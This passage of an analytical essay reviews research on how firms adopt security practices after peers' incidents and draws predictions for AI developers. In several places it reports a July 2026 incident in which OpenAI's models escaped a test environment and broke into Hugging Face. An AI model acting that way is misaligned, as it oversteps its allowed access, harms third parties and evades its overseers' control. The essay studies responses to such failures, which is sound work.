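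The limit does not apply equally to every lesson. If a break-in reveals that a version of a program lets anyone in, that one case is enough evidence for a peer with the same version. One event is a much poorer guide to broader questions, such as how many people should watch the network at night or who should have the power to stop a risky test.

### How long the lessons last

A West Coast bank manager told Kim and colleagues that some people feared a repeat of the property crash of about fifteen years earlier. The manager expected no serious crisis because many of the staff had been through the last one. But US banks failed in a second wave between 2007 and 2013. *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) compares that wave with the one from 1986 to 1992. The second wave is a reason to ask how quickly such lessons fade, though it doesn't prove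 that banks had forgotten the first, since the later shock was different.

The clearest estimates come from coal mining. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) asked whether mines learn from disasters at other mines as well as from their own. According to a summary by Brigham Young University, where Madsen worked, the data covered 20,864 US mines and 938 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006.

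| Event | Whose risk fell | Fall in the risk of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | The same mine | About 85% | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| Minor accident | The same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident | Any US mine | 2.5–3% | Present after two years, stronger after three or four, then fading |

The 85% figure is probably based on very few accidents. Madsen estimates that a given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that rate, 938 mines would have had only seven or eight further fatal accidents in total over the next two years, and an 85% fall would mean about one. The true numbers may be higher, because mines with a fatal accident are probably larger and more dangerous than average, but a few accidents can still change an estimate like this a lot.

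The effect on other mines is about a thirtieth as large, but it is spread across the whole country. Mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5–3% reduction is roughly one accident avoided a year. The effect grew in the third and fourth years, when the shock should have been wearing off, and Madsen suggests heavier regulation as the likely explanation. If so, much of the improvement at other mines came from new rules, as with Swift, and less from managers who read the news and drew their own conclusions.

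Madsen could not establish why the lessons faded at the mine itself, but suspected it was because the employees who had learned them left. About 37% of mining employees leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those who had worked at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later.

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examines how five US mine disasters between 2000 and 2014, each of which killed at least five people, affected other mines. It compares other underground mines in the same state with mines elsewhere, before and after each disaster, excluding the mines where the disasters happened. In the second year after a disaster, the rate of less severe accidents at the other mines in the state was 18% below average and productivity was 11% lower. Deaths fell by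 80%, but that figure is less reliable because deaths had also been unusually low in three of the eight quarters before the disaster.

Neighbouring mines were not inspected more than before. The number of mining managers in the state rose by about 280, or 46%, in the second year, which suggests that mines were paying for supervision and not just working more slowly. This estimate comes from a small set of yearly figures covering only four of the disasters, and it includes the mines where they happened.

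The drop in accidents did not last beyond the two years. The loss of productivity seems to have continued, though the evidence is weak. If both findings are right, the neighbouring mines kept losing productivity to their new precautions after the precautions had stopped preventing accidents. That would be a form of decoupling, in which the procedures remain but the attention behind them has lapsed.

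These neighbours responded more strongly than the mines in Madsen's nationwide average, perhaps because disasters are more shocking than single deaths and because these mines were close. Mines within 200 kilometres of a disaster responded similarly, and those within 400 responded less. Google searches for "mining accident" rose far more in Utah after the 2007 collapse at Crandall Canyon there than they did after any of the other disasters.

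The two studies found different results for the mine's own accidents. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that after a death, less severe accidents at the same mine fell by 14% in the second year, with no clear change in deaths or severe injuries, even though inspections had risen by 31% in the first year. Deaths are too rare for either study to be precise, and the later study covers only underground mines in a more recent period. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat 85% as a general rule.

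*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed a theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia shuttle disasters of 1986 and 2003, then tested it on drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error, such as a withdrawal on safety grounds, between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Afterwards, these companies concentrated on safety. They tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but applied for fewer patents. Over time they became less cautious and turned to other work, which led to later errors.

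Polidoro said that no observation in the sample showed a company keeping a sharp focus on both safety and its other goals. Forgetting is therefore partly a matter of money and attention, not only of memory. The study lists staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without an error as reasons the focus slips. After five years without an error, a company finds it harder to justify its testing budget, even if the testing prevented errors.

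Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found a more hopeful result for organizations that launched satellites and spacecraft between 1957 and 2004. These organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

However, their method has a serious weakness, because it can show learning where none occurred. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists this study among several that predict each outcome from running totals of an organization's past successes and failures. To test the approach, the paper generated 1,000 random events, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning. In one set, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, although the true chance was only 1%. The paper repeated the exercise 1,000 times, and most of the results looked statistically significant.

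This happens because the total of successes climbs between one failure and the next while the total of failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends in a failure by definition. The calculation therefore links accumulated successes to failure, and offsets that link by estimating that past failures prevent new ones. The paper then applied a better method to liver transplants, checking whether a death changed the results of the next few operations, and found little sign of learning.

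This problem is worst when an organization's own results appear on both sides of the calculation. Counts of other organizations' failures avoid that overlap, so the problem is more serious for the launch study than for Kim and Miner's findings. But a running total of others' failures can only rise, so any other steady improvement over the same years can look like learning from those failures.

### Which outside events an industry notices

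Peers can learn only from events they pay attention to. In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) studied which events the US chemical industry noticed. They counted articles about eight environmental events, chosen in similar pairs, in the trade magazine *Chemical Week*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives the number of articles in the year after each event.

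| Event | *Chemical Week* | The two newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides (1962) | 10 | 25 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on the limits of industrial growth (1972) | 1 | 17 |
| Cuyahoga River fire (1969) | 0 | 0 |
| Love Canal toxic waste site (1978) | 10 | 35 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill (1979) | 0 | 31 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (1989) | 2 | 232 |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 3 | 36 |
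| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 35 |

Neither the size of an event nor the volume of general news explains what the trade magazine *Chemical Week* covered. The two tankers each spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The *Exxon Valdez*, which newspapers covered heavily, got two articles in the magazine, while *Silent Spring* got ten with about a ninth of the newspaper coverage.

Hoffman and Ocasio conclude that an industry notices an event when outsiders hold the industry responsible or insiders fear for its image. The river fire in Cleveland burned oily waste that probably came from factories, but the local paper blamed no company and treated the fire as an embarrassment to the city. At Love Canal, a named chemical company had buried the waste, and reporters then asked about other companies' dumps. *Chemical Week* covered the *Exxon Valdez* spill mainly because people were using chemicals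 to break up the oil, and the industry's image would have suffered if those chemicals had failed.

Attention lasted only when outsiders and the industry argued about what the event meant and the outsiders' version conflicted with the industry's view of itself. *Silent Spring* created that conflict by making scientific criticisms of an industry that considered itself scientific. The industry could dismiss the critics on the first Earth Day because they were students.

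The evidence is thin, covering only eight events, one industry and a handful of articles in one magazine. Hoffman and Ocasio also derived their explanation from the same cases it explains, and they present it as a set of hypotheses. The magazine covers the chemical industry, so its limited coverage of an oil spill is unsurprising.

Even sustained attention does not always lead to learning. After *Silent Spring*, Monsanto published a parody of the book, and American Cyanamid assigned one of its leading scientists to defend pesticides. Love Canal had a more practical result. *Chemical Week*'s first editorial on the subject defended the company that had buried the waste, but the magazine later started a monthly feature on waste disposal.

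Kim and Miner's evidence suggests that companies could learn the most from near-failures, but if Hoffman and Ocasio are right, companies will mostly overlook them. An attack that somebody stops in time gives outsiders nobody to blame. Banks were an exception because a bank's decline and recovery show up in its financial results, which other banks can read. A foiled break-in leaves no such public trace, and even the organization where it happens may not recognize it as a warning. OpenAI, for example, missed early signs before its models broke into Hugging Face.

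## How directors, security managers and engineers copy one another

Practices can spread even when the trade press does not cover the incident that prompted them, because people carry them from one organization to another. Directors sit on several companies' boards, security managers follow what others in their field recommend, and engineers read about break-ins at organizations like their own.

### Directors with IT skills after Target and Equifax

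The 2013 theft from the retailer Target compromised more than 40 million accounts, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Critical Update Needed* (2017). In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax disclosed a more notorious theft of consumers' records. *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*, a doctoral thesis, examines whether these breaches made other firms more likely to choose new directors with IT skills. It assumes that the breaches made other firms see their IT risk as higher without changing the risk itself.

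After the Target breach, firms became more likely to pick a new director with IT skills, but after the Equifax breach their choices did not change. The thesis attributes the difference to a shortage of suitable people. The IT-skilled directors whom firms appointed after Equifax had less experience, yet their pay rose, as one would expect if many boards were competing for few candidates. Alternatively, the most worried boards may have already found their expert after Target. That would have reduced demand, and pay does not normally rise when demand falls, though directors' pay may have been rising anyway.

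If the thesis is right, a second notorious incident can have less effect than the first because boards have already recruited the available experts. The shortage may be less severe below board level, since a company can promote its own staff. Ashraf found that peers of breached firms added cybersecurity experts at that level.

The thesis measures appointments, not what the new directors did. Betsy Atkins, lead independent director of HD Supply, a distributor of industrial products, told the Wall Street Journal in *Boards Seek Bigger Role in Thwarting Hackers* that the Equifax news led her board to review the company's whole cybersecurity programme. The review found that the company had no formal procedure for a ransomware attack, a kind of attack that had played no part in the Equifax breach. Such a review is more useful than copying whatever Equifax did next, but this is one director's account,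 and it reflects well on her board.

### Peers that companies choose for themselves

A board that wants to know whether its arrangements are normal has to choose companies to compare itself with. Large US companies usually already have a list, called a *peer group*, originally used to show investors that their executives' pay is in line with pay elsewhere. Nili (2026), in *Peer Group Governance*, collected these lists by hand for companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 2005 to 2021. About 93% of the companies now use a peer group, typically with 14 to 17 members, but the size ranges from two to more than 700. In 2019, American Airlines listed six peers and the energy company Sempra listed 126.

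Nili found that a company became more likely to make a governance change after its chosen peers had made it. The changes included adding women or independent directors to the board, putting every director up for election each year, and letting shareholders nominate candidates on the company's own ballot. None of these is a security practice, so the study bears on security only by analogy.

Companies choose their own peers, so the pattern does not prove influence. A company that intends to add independent directors might fill its peer group with companies that already have them. Or it might have chosen its peers years ago because their managers and shareholders resembled its own. In both cases the peers would change first and the company second, even if nobody at the company had paid attention to them.

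In one test, Nili replaced each company's chosen peers with the ten companies in its industry closest to it in market value. The link did not appear for these substitutes, so a trend among companies of the same industry and size cannot explain it. The test does little to rule out self-selection, because a company knows things about possible peers that industry and market value don't capture. Nili also found a stronger link where companies named each other as peers. This is consistent with influence, but companies that name each other are probably also the most alike.

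Most peer lists change little from year to year, which makes it less likely that companies generally pick peers to suit a change they are about to make. But some lists change sharply when a company is going through a transition, and Nili says the results "do not prove causation". Directors, chief executives and company lawyers said in interviews that peers gave them ideas and helped them present a reform as standard practice. A stronger test would use a change that peers had to make for a reason irrelevant to the company. Security incidents rarely allow this test, because the company hears about an incident directly as well as through its peers.

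Peers can also give a board a reason to keep things as they are. In 2024 American Tower opposed a proposal to change its 25% shareholding threshold for calling a special meeting. It pointed out that more than 65% of its 23 peers had a threshold at least that high or did not let shareholders call such meetings. A company could defend weak security the same way, by pointing to peers that do no better.

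### A European law and American boards

A law, like Swift's rules, reaches companies that would have ignored an incident. The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. The regulation covers any US company with users in the EU, requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

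Klein, Manini and Shi (2021), in *Across the Pond*, studied the statements that more than 2,000 US companies sent to shareholders before their annual meetings. They compared the year before June 2015, when EU governments approved a draft of the GDPR, with the year after the law's adoption. The share of boards that discussed cyber risk rose from 10.70% to 23.12%. The share that explicitly assigned responsibility for it to the full board or a committee rose from 8.93% to 17.30%. The GDPR did not require US boards to do either.

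Firms whose boards changed most between 2014 and 2016 were less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach from 2017 to 2019. Klein and colleagues argue that cosmetic changes would not have had this effect, but the changes may not have caused the difference. A board that responds promptly to a new law probably oversees a better-run company, which might have suffered fewer breaches anyway. The boards of firms with the highest cyber risk also made the most changes, and a firm with unusually high risk in one period often looks safer in the next, even if its board does nothing.

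It is also uncertain how much of the boards' response the GDPR caused. Using difference-in-differences, Klein and colleagues found that healthcare companies, which already had to follow US rules on patient data, changed less than others. This suggests that the law mattered. But on three measures, companies with more business in the EU responded no more than companies with less. Klein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the law's influence spread well beyond the firms it affected most. A simpler explanation is that boards were worried about something else, and the researchers concede that prominent attacks and breaches probably contributed.

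Boards may also have recruited from the same small supply of experts in response to the law and to the incidents. In the year after the law's adoption, which ended in May 2017, almost a quarter of the boards had at least one director with cybersecurity or IT knowledge. Equifax disclosed its breach a few months later, so the earlier recruitment may help to explain why boards then found so few experienced candidates.

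### Why security managers follow the herd

Boards usually leave the choice of security tools to a security manager. The manager is supposed to compare a tool's cost with the losses it would prevent, but can't calculate those losses because nobody has reliable figures on how often break-ins happen or what they cost.

Shao, Siponen and Pahnila (2019), in *To Calculate or To Follow Others*, used the economic theory of *reputational herding* to explain why managers copy one another. When employers can't tell whether a decision was good, they judge a manager partly by whether other capable managers decided the same way. A manager who follows the others looks competent and shares the blame with them if the choice turns out badly. The theory predicts that managers with good reputations will follow others more, because they have more to lose.

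Shao and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,042 Finnish companies and used 106 of the replies. Managers were more likely to set aside their own opinions when deciding whether to use a security standard if they rated their own reputations higher or felt less able to predict the standard's benefits. Those who set aside their own opinions reported using the standard more. The journal version, *Shall We Follow* (Shao, Siponen and Liu, 2020), calls this a "let's follow others" strategy.

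The questionnaire is weak evidence for that description, because none of its questions on this point mentions other companies. One statement that managers rated was that their use of the standard was not "totally based on my own preferences". A manager who used the standard because the government required it would agree with that, as would one who copied other companies. Answers about setting aside one's own opinion overlapped with answers about legal requirements, scoring 0.54 on a measure that approaches 1 when two sets of questions capture the same thing. The survey therefore suggests that many managers do not rely wholly on their own judgement, but it can't establish whom they follow. Hajizada and colleagues cite it as evidence of herding in the choice of security products, although its questions were about standards.

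### When copying is sensible

Copying makes sense when other people know something that the copier doesn't. Suppose managers at a hundred companies choose in turn between two network monitoring products, A and B, one of which is better. Each manager tests both, and the test identifies the better product two times out of three. Managers can see what earlier managers chose but not their test results.

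The first manager has only one test to go on and follows it. The second does the same, since a result that contradicts the first choice leaves the evidence evenly balanced. Suppose both choose A, and then the third manager's test favours B. There are now two tests for A and one for B, so A is twice as likely to be the better product:

(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) ÷ (1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2

The third manager should therefore choose A in spite of the test. The third would have chosen A whatever the test showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. Everyone after that chooses A too. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

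| How a manager chooses | Chance of getting the better product |
|---|---|
| Follows own test | 67% |
| Follows the herd once it has formed | 80% |
| Sees all hundred test results | More than 99.9% |

Each manager who copies does better than one who relies on a single test. But the whole industry ends up with the worse product one time in five, and the hundredth manager may think 99 companies have confirmed a choice that rests on two tests.

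If the first companies chose a security product because it was fashionable or easy to defend to a board, their choices are no evidence that it works. A practice that works at a large bank may fail at a small hospital that has nobody to watch the alerts. When every company runs the same product, a single flaw exposes them all. Copying is safest when the right answer is the same for everyone and the early adopters had good reason to know it, as when a competent team finds that attackers are using a flaw in a common program and installs the patch.

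### Engineers who hear that a similar organization was hacked

In 2021, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies about what leads developers to adopt security practices (*DASP*, 2022). One of them, a lecturer and software engineer at a European educational organization, said the team there "started caring a bit more" after hackers got into similar organizations. The team decided to do better than the victims and turned on near-maximum security restrictions almost everywhere.

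The team already had many of the features it turned on, but had left them off because they might be cumbersome. It may not have had to buy anything, so a study based on a database of installed products, like that of Hajizada and colleagues, could have missed a substantive response of this kind. The features were presumably just as cumbersome afterwards, and it's unclear from the interview whether the team kept them on.

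This is the clearest account of an incident changing work at a peer organization, but it comes from one person, and the interviews as a whole support it only loosely. Larios-Vargas and colleagues recorded awareness of risks and incidents as a motive for 26 of the 28 people they interviewed, including all 19 engineers, but that category also includes general reading of security news. Only nine people talked about learning from actual incidents. The researchers recruited the engineers through their own industry contacts, and engineers who agreed to talk about security for an hour may care about it more than most.

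Colleagues may influence how people treat security more than victims at other organizations do. All 28 people mentioned how others in their organization or profession treat security, and a video game engineer said, "if nobody else takes it seriously, I'll never take it seriously". A frightening story from another organization may therefore have little effect on one engineer unless the rest of the team also reacts to it.

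### Fifty thousand Facebook users

Interviews can't establish what people would have done if they had not known about their peers. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, tested this directly with 50,000 Facebook users. Each user saw one of eight announcements promoting security features. Seven of the announcements mentioned, in different ways, that the user's friends used the features, and the eighth did not mention friends. There were three features:

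- Login Notifications, which alert users to logins on their account
- Login Approvals, a form of two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password
- Trusted Contacts, which lets chosen friends vouch for a user who has lost access

The simplest message, which told people how many of their friends used the features, worked best. It led 37% more viewers to explore the features than the announcement that did not mention friends, and more people adopted them as a result. But among people who explored a feature, those who had seen a message about friends were no more likely to adopt it than those who had not.

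If organizations behave the same way, a peer's incident or new practice may draw their attention to security without making the remedy cheaper or easier to accept. HD Supply's review fits this pattern, since the news from Equifax prompted it and HD Supply's own weaknesses determined what it found. The comparison is loose, though, because a Facebook user can turn on a feature in a minute without anyone's approval.

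Das's separate analysis of Facebook data, *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, found that having some friends who used two-factor authentication made the vast majority of people less likely to use it. The effect turned positive only when many friends used it. Das suspects that the first people to adopt a security feature seem paranoid, so others conclude that it isn't for them. No randomized experiment has tested this explanation, and the friends of early adopters may differ from other people in ways the analysis missed. Earlier experiments described in *Can social influence be exploited to compromise security* (2019) also found that people were much more likely to adopt a behaviour after several contacts had done so than after one.

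Das reports in *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security* that the negative effect did not appear for Trusted Contacts. In the talk *Social Cybersecurity*, Das concludes that social influence helps security features that other people can see and take part in, and often hurts the rest. If the same holds for companies, measures that peers can see should spread more easily, whether or not they keep attackers out.

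Explaining a security feature clearly can work about as well as telling people how many of their friends use it. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021) ran later experiments on Facebook with an average of 622,419 users each. Messages that stressed users' responsibility for their own security raised the rate at which people clicked to turn on two-factor authentication by more than 30%, and messages that explained how it works raised it by nearly 30%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 37%, which is for people who explored a feature.

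### Groups that share information

Security staff in many industries exchange information about attacks through informal groups and through formal bodies such as the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that serve US banks, hospitals and other sectors. In the example of the two monitoring products, such a group would help a great deal if its members shared their test results, but hardly at all if they shared only the names of the products they had bought. Members could also report foiled attacks, which their peers would otherwise seldom hear about.

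There is little evidence on how well these groups work. All nine security specialists whom Larios-Vargas and colleagues interviewed, and 11 of the 19 engineers, mentioned taking part in professional communities as a way for developers to learn security skills. The interviews did not measure whether those communities changed anyone's defences. Members who fear lawsuits may share only harmless details, such as which email address a failed attack came from, and not why their monitoring missed an intruder for six months.

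## What the cases have in common and what they predict for AI developers

Directors, security managers and engineers mostly copy one another by choice. In about half of the cases below, nobody could have forced a peer organization to change its defences. The hospital, GDPR and peer-group cases did not start from a single salient incident, but they show how practices last or spread.

| Case | Who could compel peers | What researchers measured | Change beyond announcement | Observed for |
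|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches at US listed companies (Ashraf) | Regulator and auditors, on financial controls only | Reported control weaknesses, expert appointments | Probably: fewer weaknesses, more experts | Later annual reports |
| The breached companies themselves (Bana and colleagues) | Nobody directly | Job advertisements | Slight rise in security jobs | Six months |
| Ransomware attacks (Hajizada and colleagues) | Nobody | Security products installed | Victims yes, unattacked firms not detectably | Two to three years |
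| US hospitals (Angst and colleagues) | Regulators, in part | Tools owned, breaches | More tools, but no fewer breaches | Nine years |
| Bangladesh Bank theft | Swift, by contract | Attestations, fraudulent messages | Yes, though about a fifth of those attesting in 2022 reported gaps | Seven years of figures |
| US bank failures and near-failures (Kim and Miner) | Supervisors, but not on which lessons to draw | Banks' survival | Better survival, practices unknown | Years, over many failures |
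| US mine disasters (Gowrisankaran and colleagues) | Safety regulators | Accidents, productivity | Fewer accidents, then back to normal | A little over two years |
| Target and Equifax breaches (a doctoral thesis) | Nobody | Skills of new directors | More IT skills after Target, not after Equifax | Appointments only |
| The EU's GDPR (Klein and colleagues) | EU governments | Boards' oversight of cyber risk | More oversight, and fewer breaches where boards changed most | About three years |
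| Chosen peer groups (Nili) | Nobody | Governance reforms | Yes, companies followed their peers | Sixteen years |

Where researchers measured both victims and peers, the victims usually changed more. Most of the measures are purchases, appointments or statements, which are weak evidence of changes in daily work.

The cases differ on whether peers act at all. Ashraf found that they did, while the ransomware study detected no response among unattacked firms. Both results can be right, because a company can appoint an expert or turn on features it already owns without adding a new kind of product.

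The cases also give mixed evidence on compulsion. Swift's mandatory rules have lasted, but Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals gained much less from early security spending when a law had pushed them into it. Compulsion may be better at keeping a practice in place than at ensuring it is the right one. The mines had a regulator with real powers, yet inspections at neighbouring mines did not increase after a disaster, and the improvement there faded. A regulator that does not inspect more often after a disaster may add little to what managers would have done anyway.

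The Swift case also has the longest record of any single incident, partly because Swift requires a report every year. If hotels had kept up a precaution since a rival's breach in 2016, nobody would have counted how many did. The cases are therefore better evidence that checked practices last than that unchecked ones disappear.

### A model of how a practice spreads

A small model helps to separate the pressures at work. Suppose that each month, every peer that does not have a practice adopts it with probability

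a + s × e^(−t/τ) + b × F

Here *t* is the number of months since the incident, starting at zero, and *F* is the share of peers that already have the practice. The shock of the incident adds *s* in the first month, and τ (tau) sets how slowly it fades. Imitation adds *b* × *F*, so it grows as more peers adopt. A constant pressure such as a mandate adds *a*. The numbers below are illustrative and not fitted to data.

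If the shock is the only influence (*a* and *b* are both zero), with *s* = 10% and τ = 3 months, a peer that has not yet adopted has a 10% chance of doing so in the first month, 7.2% in the second and 5.1% in the third. By the eighth month the chance is below 1%. Adoption levels off near 30% of peers, and nearly nine in ten of those adopt within six months.

Peers also drop practices. If 2% of adopters do so each month, the share with the practice peaks at 26% after eight months and falls to about 16% after three years. A survey in the eighth month would overstate the lasting change, because about two fifths of the gain would be lost by the three-year mark.

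The next table adds imitation (*b* = 10%) or a mandate (*a* = 10%) to the same shock. In every row but the first, 2% of adopters drop the practice each month and can later adopt it again.

| Version | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock only, nobody drops the practice | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shock only | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Shock and imitation | 45% | 62% | 72% |
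| Shock and mandate | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Shock and mandate, lifted after one year | 73% | 58% | 45% |

With imitation, adoption keeps rising long after the shock has faded. It settles where the peers joining each month, *b* × *F* × (1 − *F*), balance those leaving, 2% × *F*. That gives

F = 1 − 2%/b

or 80% when *b* is 10%. If *b* is below 2%, imitation cannot replace the peers that leave, and the practice dies out. With a mandate the balance is *a*/(*a* + 2%), or 83%. That happens to be close to the 86% of Swift's customers that attested in 2023, but the resemblance means nothing because another value of *a* would have given another figure.

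The imitation row is too optimistic if peers copy only what they can see. The 72% would then be the share of companies that have announced the practice, and the share using it could be anything below that. The mandate row has adoption rising too smoothly, since real mandates have deadlines and adoption would bunch just before them.

If new adoption of a security practice stops within six months of an incident, companies were probably reacting to the incident itself. If adoption continues after the news has died down, and companies adopt after the peers they watch, imitation is more likely. When a mandate is lifted, whether companies keep the practice shows whether they had come to value it for itself.

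### Few companies, and rivals

The leading AI developers differ from the banks and hospitals above in ways that change what the model implies. The most obvious difference is that there are few of them. With five peers, *F* can only move in steps of 20 points. In the shock-only version, each peer has a 30% chance of ever adopting, so there is about a one in six chance that none of them does. If one of the five adopts, an observer can't tell whether that reflects the industry's reaction or one manager's temperament.

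Collective action can also be easier in an industry with few companies. *When have warning shots led to international...*, an essay on past disasters, describes how the US nuclear industry set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The institute wrote standards, inspected plants and let operators compare their results. The accident released very little radiation, but it damaged every operator's reputation, and US regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the arrangement. This is the closest precedent for a small industry building its own outside check, although a government regulator backed it.

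An association of leading companies can also do harm. Yue et al. (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, studied the association of leading Manhattan banks that regulated the city's banking before the government did. The elite banks that controlled it let non-member banks fail. The failures spread to the members, and the crises grew beyond what the association could control. If the largest AI developers wrote security rules to suit themselves and left smaller ones out, an incident at a small developer could likewise harm the large ones.

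Competition makes it harder for companies to take precautions that slow them down. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that everyone benefits from preparing for failure while the company that slows down bears the costs, so each company has reason to leave the preparation to others. A company can install a firewall without losing anything to its competitors, but it might lose customers if it holds back a model for two months.

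Mengesha also points to a proposal from Anthropic under which a company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. The clause is defensible, because one company's restraint does little good if a rival carries on. But in the model it works as imitation in reverse, with companies dropping a practice faster when more of their peers lack it.

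Developers also depend on the same suppliers, such as the cloud companies that rent them computers and the sites that host their code and models. A repair at a shared supplier reaches every customer without anyone having to copy it, and so does a flaw. A supplier could in principle do what Swift did and make security a condition of service. But banks had no good alternative to Swift, whereas a large AI developer might leave a cloud company that imposed unwelcome rules.

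AI systems change quickly too. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay from before the July 2026 incident, notes that developers retrain and replace their models frequently. A bank's rule about who may approve a payment keeps working from year to year, but a monitor that catches one model's misbehaviour may miss the next model's. Developers would have to renew the practice with every release, so a dropout rate of 2% a month is probably too low for them. At 10% a month, only about 1% of peers in the shock-only version would still have the practice after three years.

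The cases also differ in who gets hurt. A robbed bank loses its own money, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face. A peer developer that learns from the incident is therefore partly protecting other people, which gives it a weaker commercial reason to act. Liability could shift some of the cost back to developers. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo argues that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless, which is difficult while nobody agrees on what reasonable care with AI means. This should get easier as safeguards spread, since a company without a safeguard that most of its rivals use is easier to call careless, and court rulings could then make adopting that safeguard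 close to mandatory.

### Six predictions

The six predictions below were written after the July 2026 incident and the first responses to it, so agreement with those responses doesn't prove foresight. The predictions follow from the earlier cases, and later events can still contradict them.

1. Most leading developers will take cheap, visible steps within about three months, such as a public statement, a new policy or a named team. Listed companies wrote more about cybersecurity in the first annual report after a competitor's breach. Silence from several leading developers would count against this.

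2. Changes that slow research or delay a product will come later and reach fewer companies. A year after the incident, no more than half of the leading developers will have made one that an outsider can confirm. Breached companies themselves took about three months just to start advertising more security jobs, and they had more reason to hurry.

3. Developers will repair the specific failure before the general weakness. They will tighten the kind of test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from sooner than they search for other ways in which their own models could do harm. The contrary example is HD Supply, whose board responded to the Equifax breach by reviewing its whole programme and found an unrelated gap. Several reviews like that, with published results, would show that this prediction is too gloomy.

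4. After two or three years, the practices still in use will mostly be those that an outsider can check and has some power to enforce. Being told about a weakness seems to matter as well as being punished for it. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a study of laws on disclosing data breaches, mentions research by Zhuang in which firms improved their security after someone informed them of their own vulnerability. An unchecked practice that survived a change of leadership and a few new generations of models would be evidence against the prediction.

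5. Few developers will volunteer information about their own near-failures, for the same reasons that companies keep quiet about breaches. There may be an exception in the first weeks, when another company is already taking most of the blame and a confession is cheap. The real test is whether such reports continue once attention has moved elsewhere.

6. A second incident of the same kind will produce fewer new measures than the first. AI developers draw on a small pool of security and safety specialists, and boards may have run short of experienced candidates in the same way after Target. An incident that was much worse than the first, or that hurt the public directly, would not be a fair test.

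The fourth has the most support, from Swift and from the contrasting case of the mines, but most of that evidence comes from one network. The fifth has the least, because researchers can hardly count incidents that companies did not share.

### What AI safety writers expected from a warning shot

AI safety writers had argued for years about a similar question. They call an alarming but survivable AI failure a *warning shot*, and *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) applied the term to the July events. Much of the earlier debate was about whether a scare would lead governments to restrain AI development, which is a much larger change than any in the table.

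The sceptical case often starts from COVID-19. In 2021 Nate Soares, who posts online as So8res, urged people worried about AI to practise by pressing governments on dangerous pathogen research, particularly gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or deadly. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) reports that the effort achieved almost nothing, although the research has few defenders and little money behind it. Soares expected governments to do worse on AI, which has enormous sums behind it and poses a more abstract danger.

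lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, had already rejected the comparison with COVID-19 and expected a major disaster at an AI laboratory to bring severe limits. One reply to Soares, from Daniel Kokotajlo, was that governments can handle a hard problem well after failing at an easier one, so a single failure proves little. Another commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. This also fits the companies in the table, which bought a few more products and wrote more words but rarely gave up anything they valued.

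Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, replied that they had never hoped for much from governments. Hubinger hoped a warning shot would change the big AI companies that already took the risk seriously. Shah thought one would make it easier to persuade companies to use particular safety techniques. The cases give their view some support, since peer organizations do respond to incidents elsewhere without any new law.

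Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%. If one came, he thought there was about an 80% chance that people would shift resources towards safety and push capabilities more cautiously, and about a 70% chance that this would be enough, which implies a 56% chance of success after a warning shot. Oliver Habryka offered to bet against the 80% estimate. Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%, but gave low odds to three further steps: that the safety community would have a good plan (50%), that it would have enough influence to get the plan carried out (35%), and that the plan would make the difference between disaster and a good future (5%). Multiplying all four gives 0.66%.

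Larsen and Lifland answered slightly different questions, since Lifland considered only worlds that were otherwise heading for disaster. But most of the gap between their estimates comes from whether a response would be enough, not whether anyone would respond. Studies of breached companies can inform the first part of Larsen's estimate, and they suggest that 80% is high if the shift has to involve significant sacrifices. They provide almost no evidence about whether such a shift would prevent a catastrophe.

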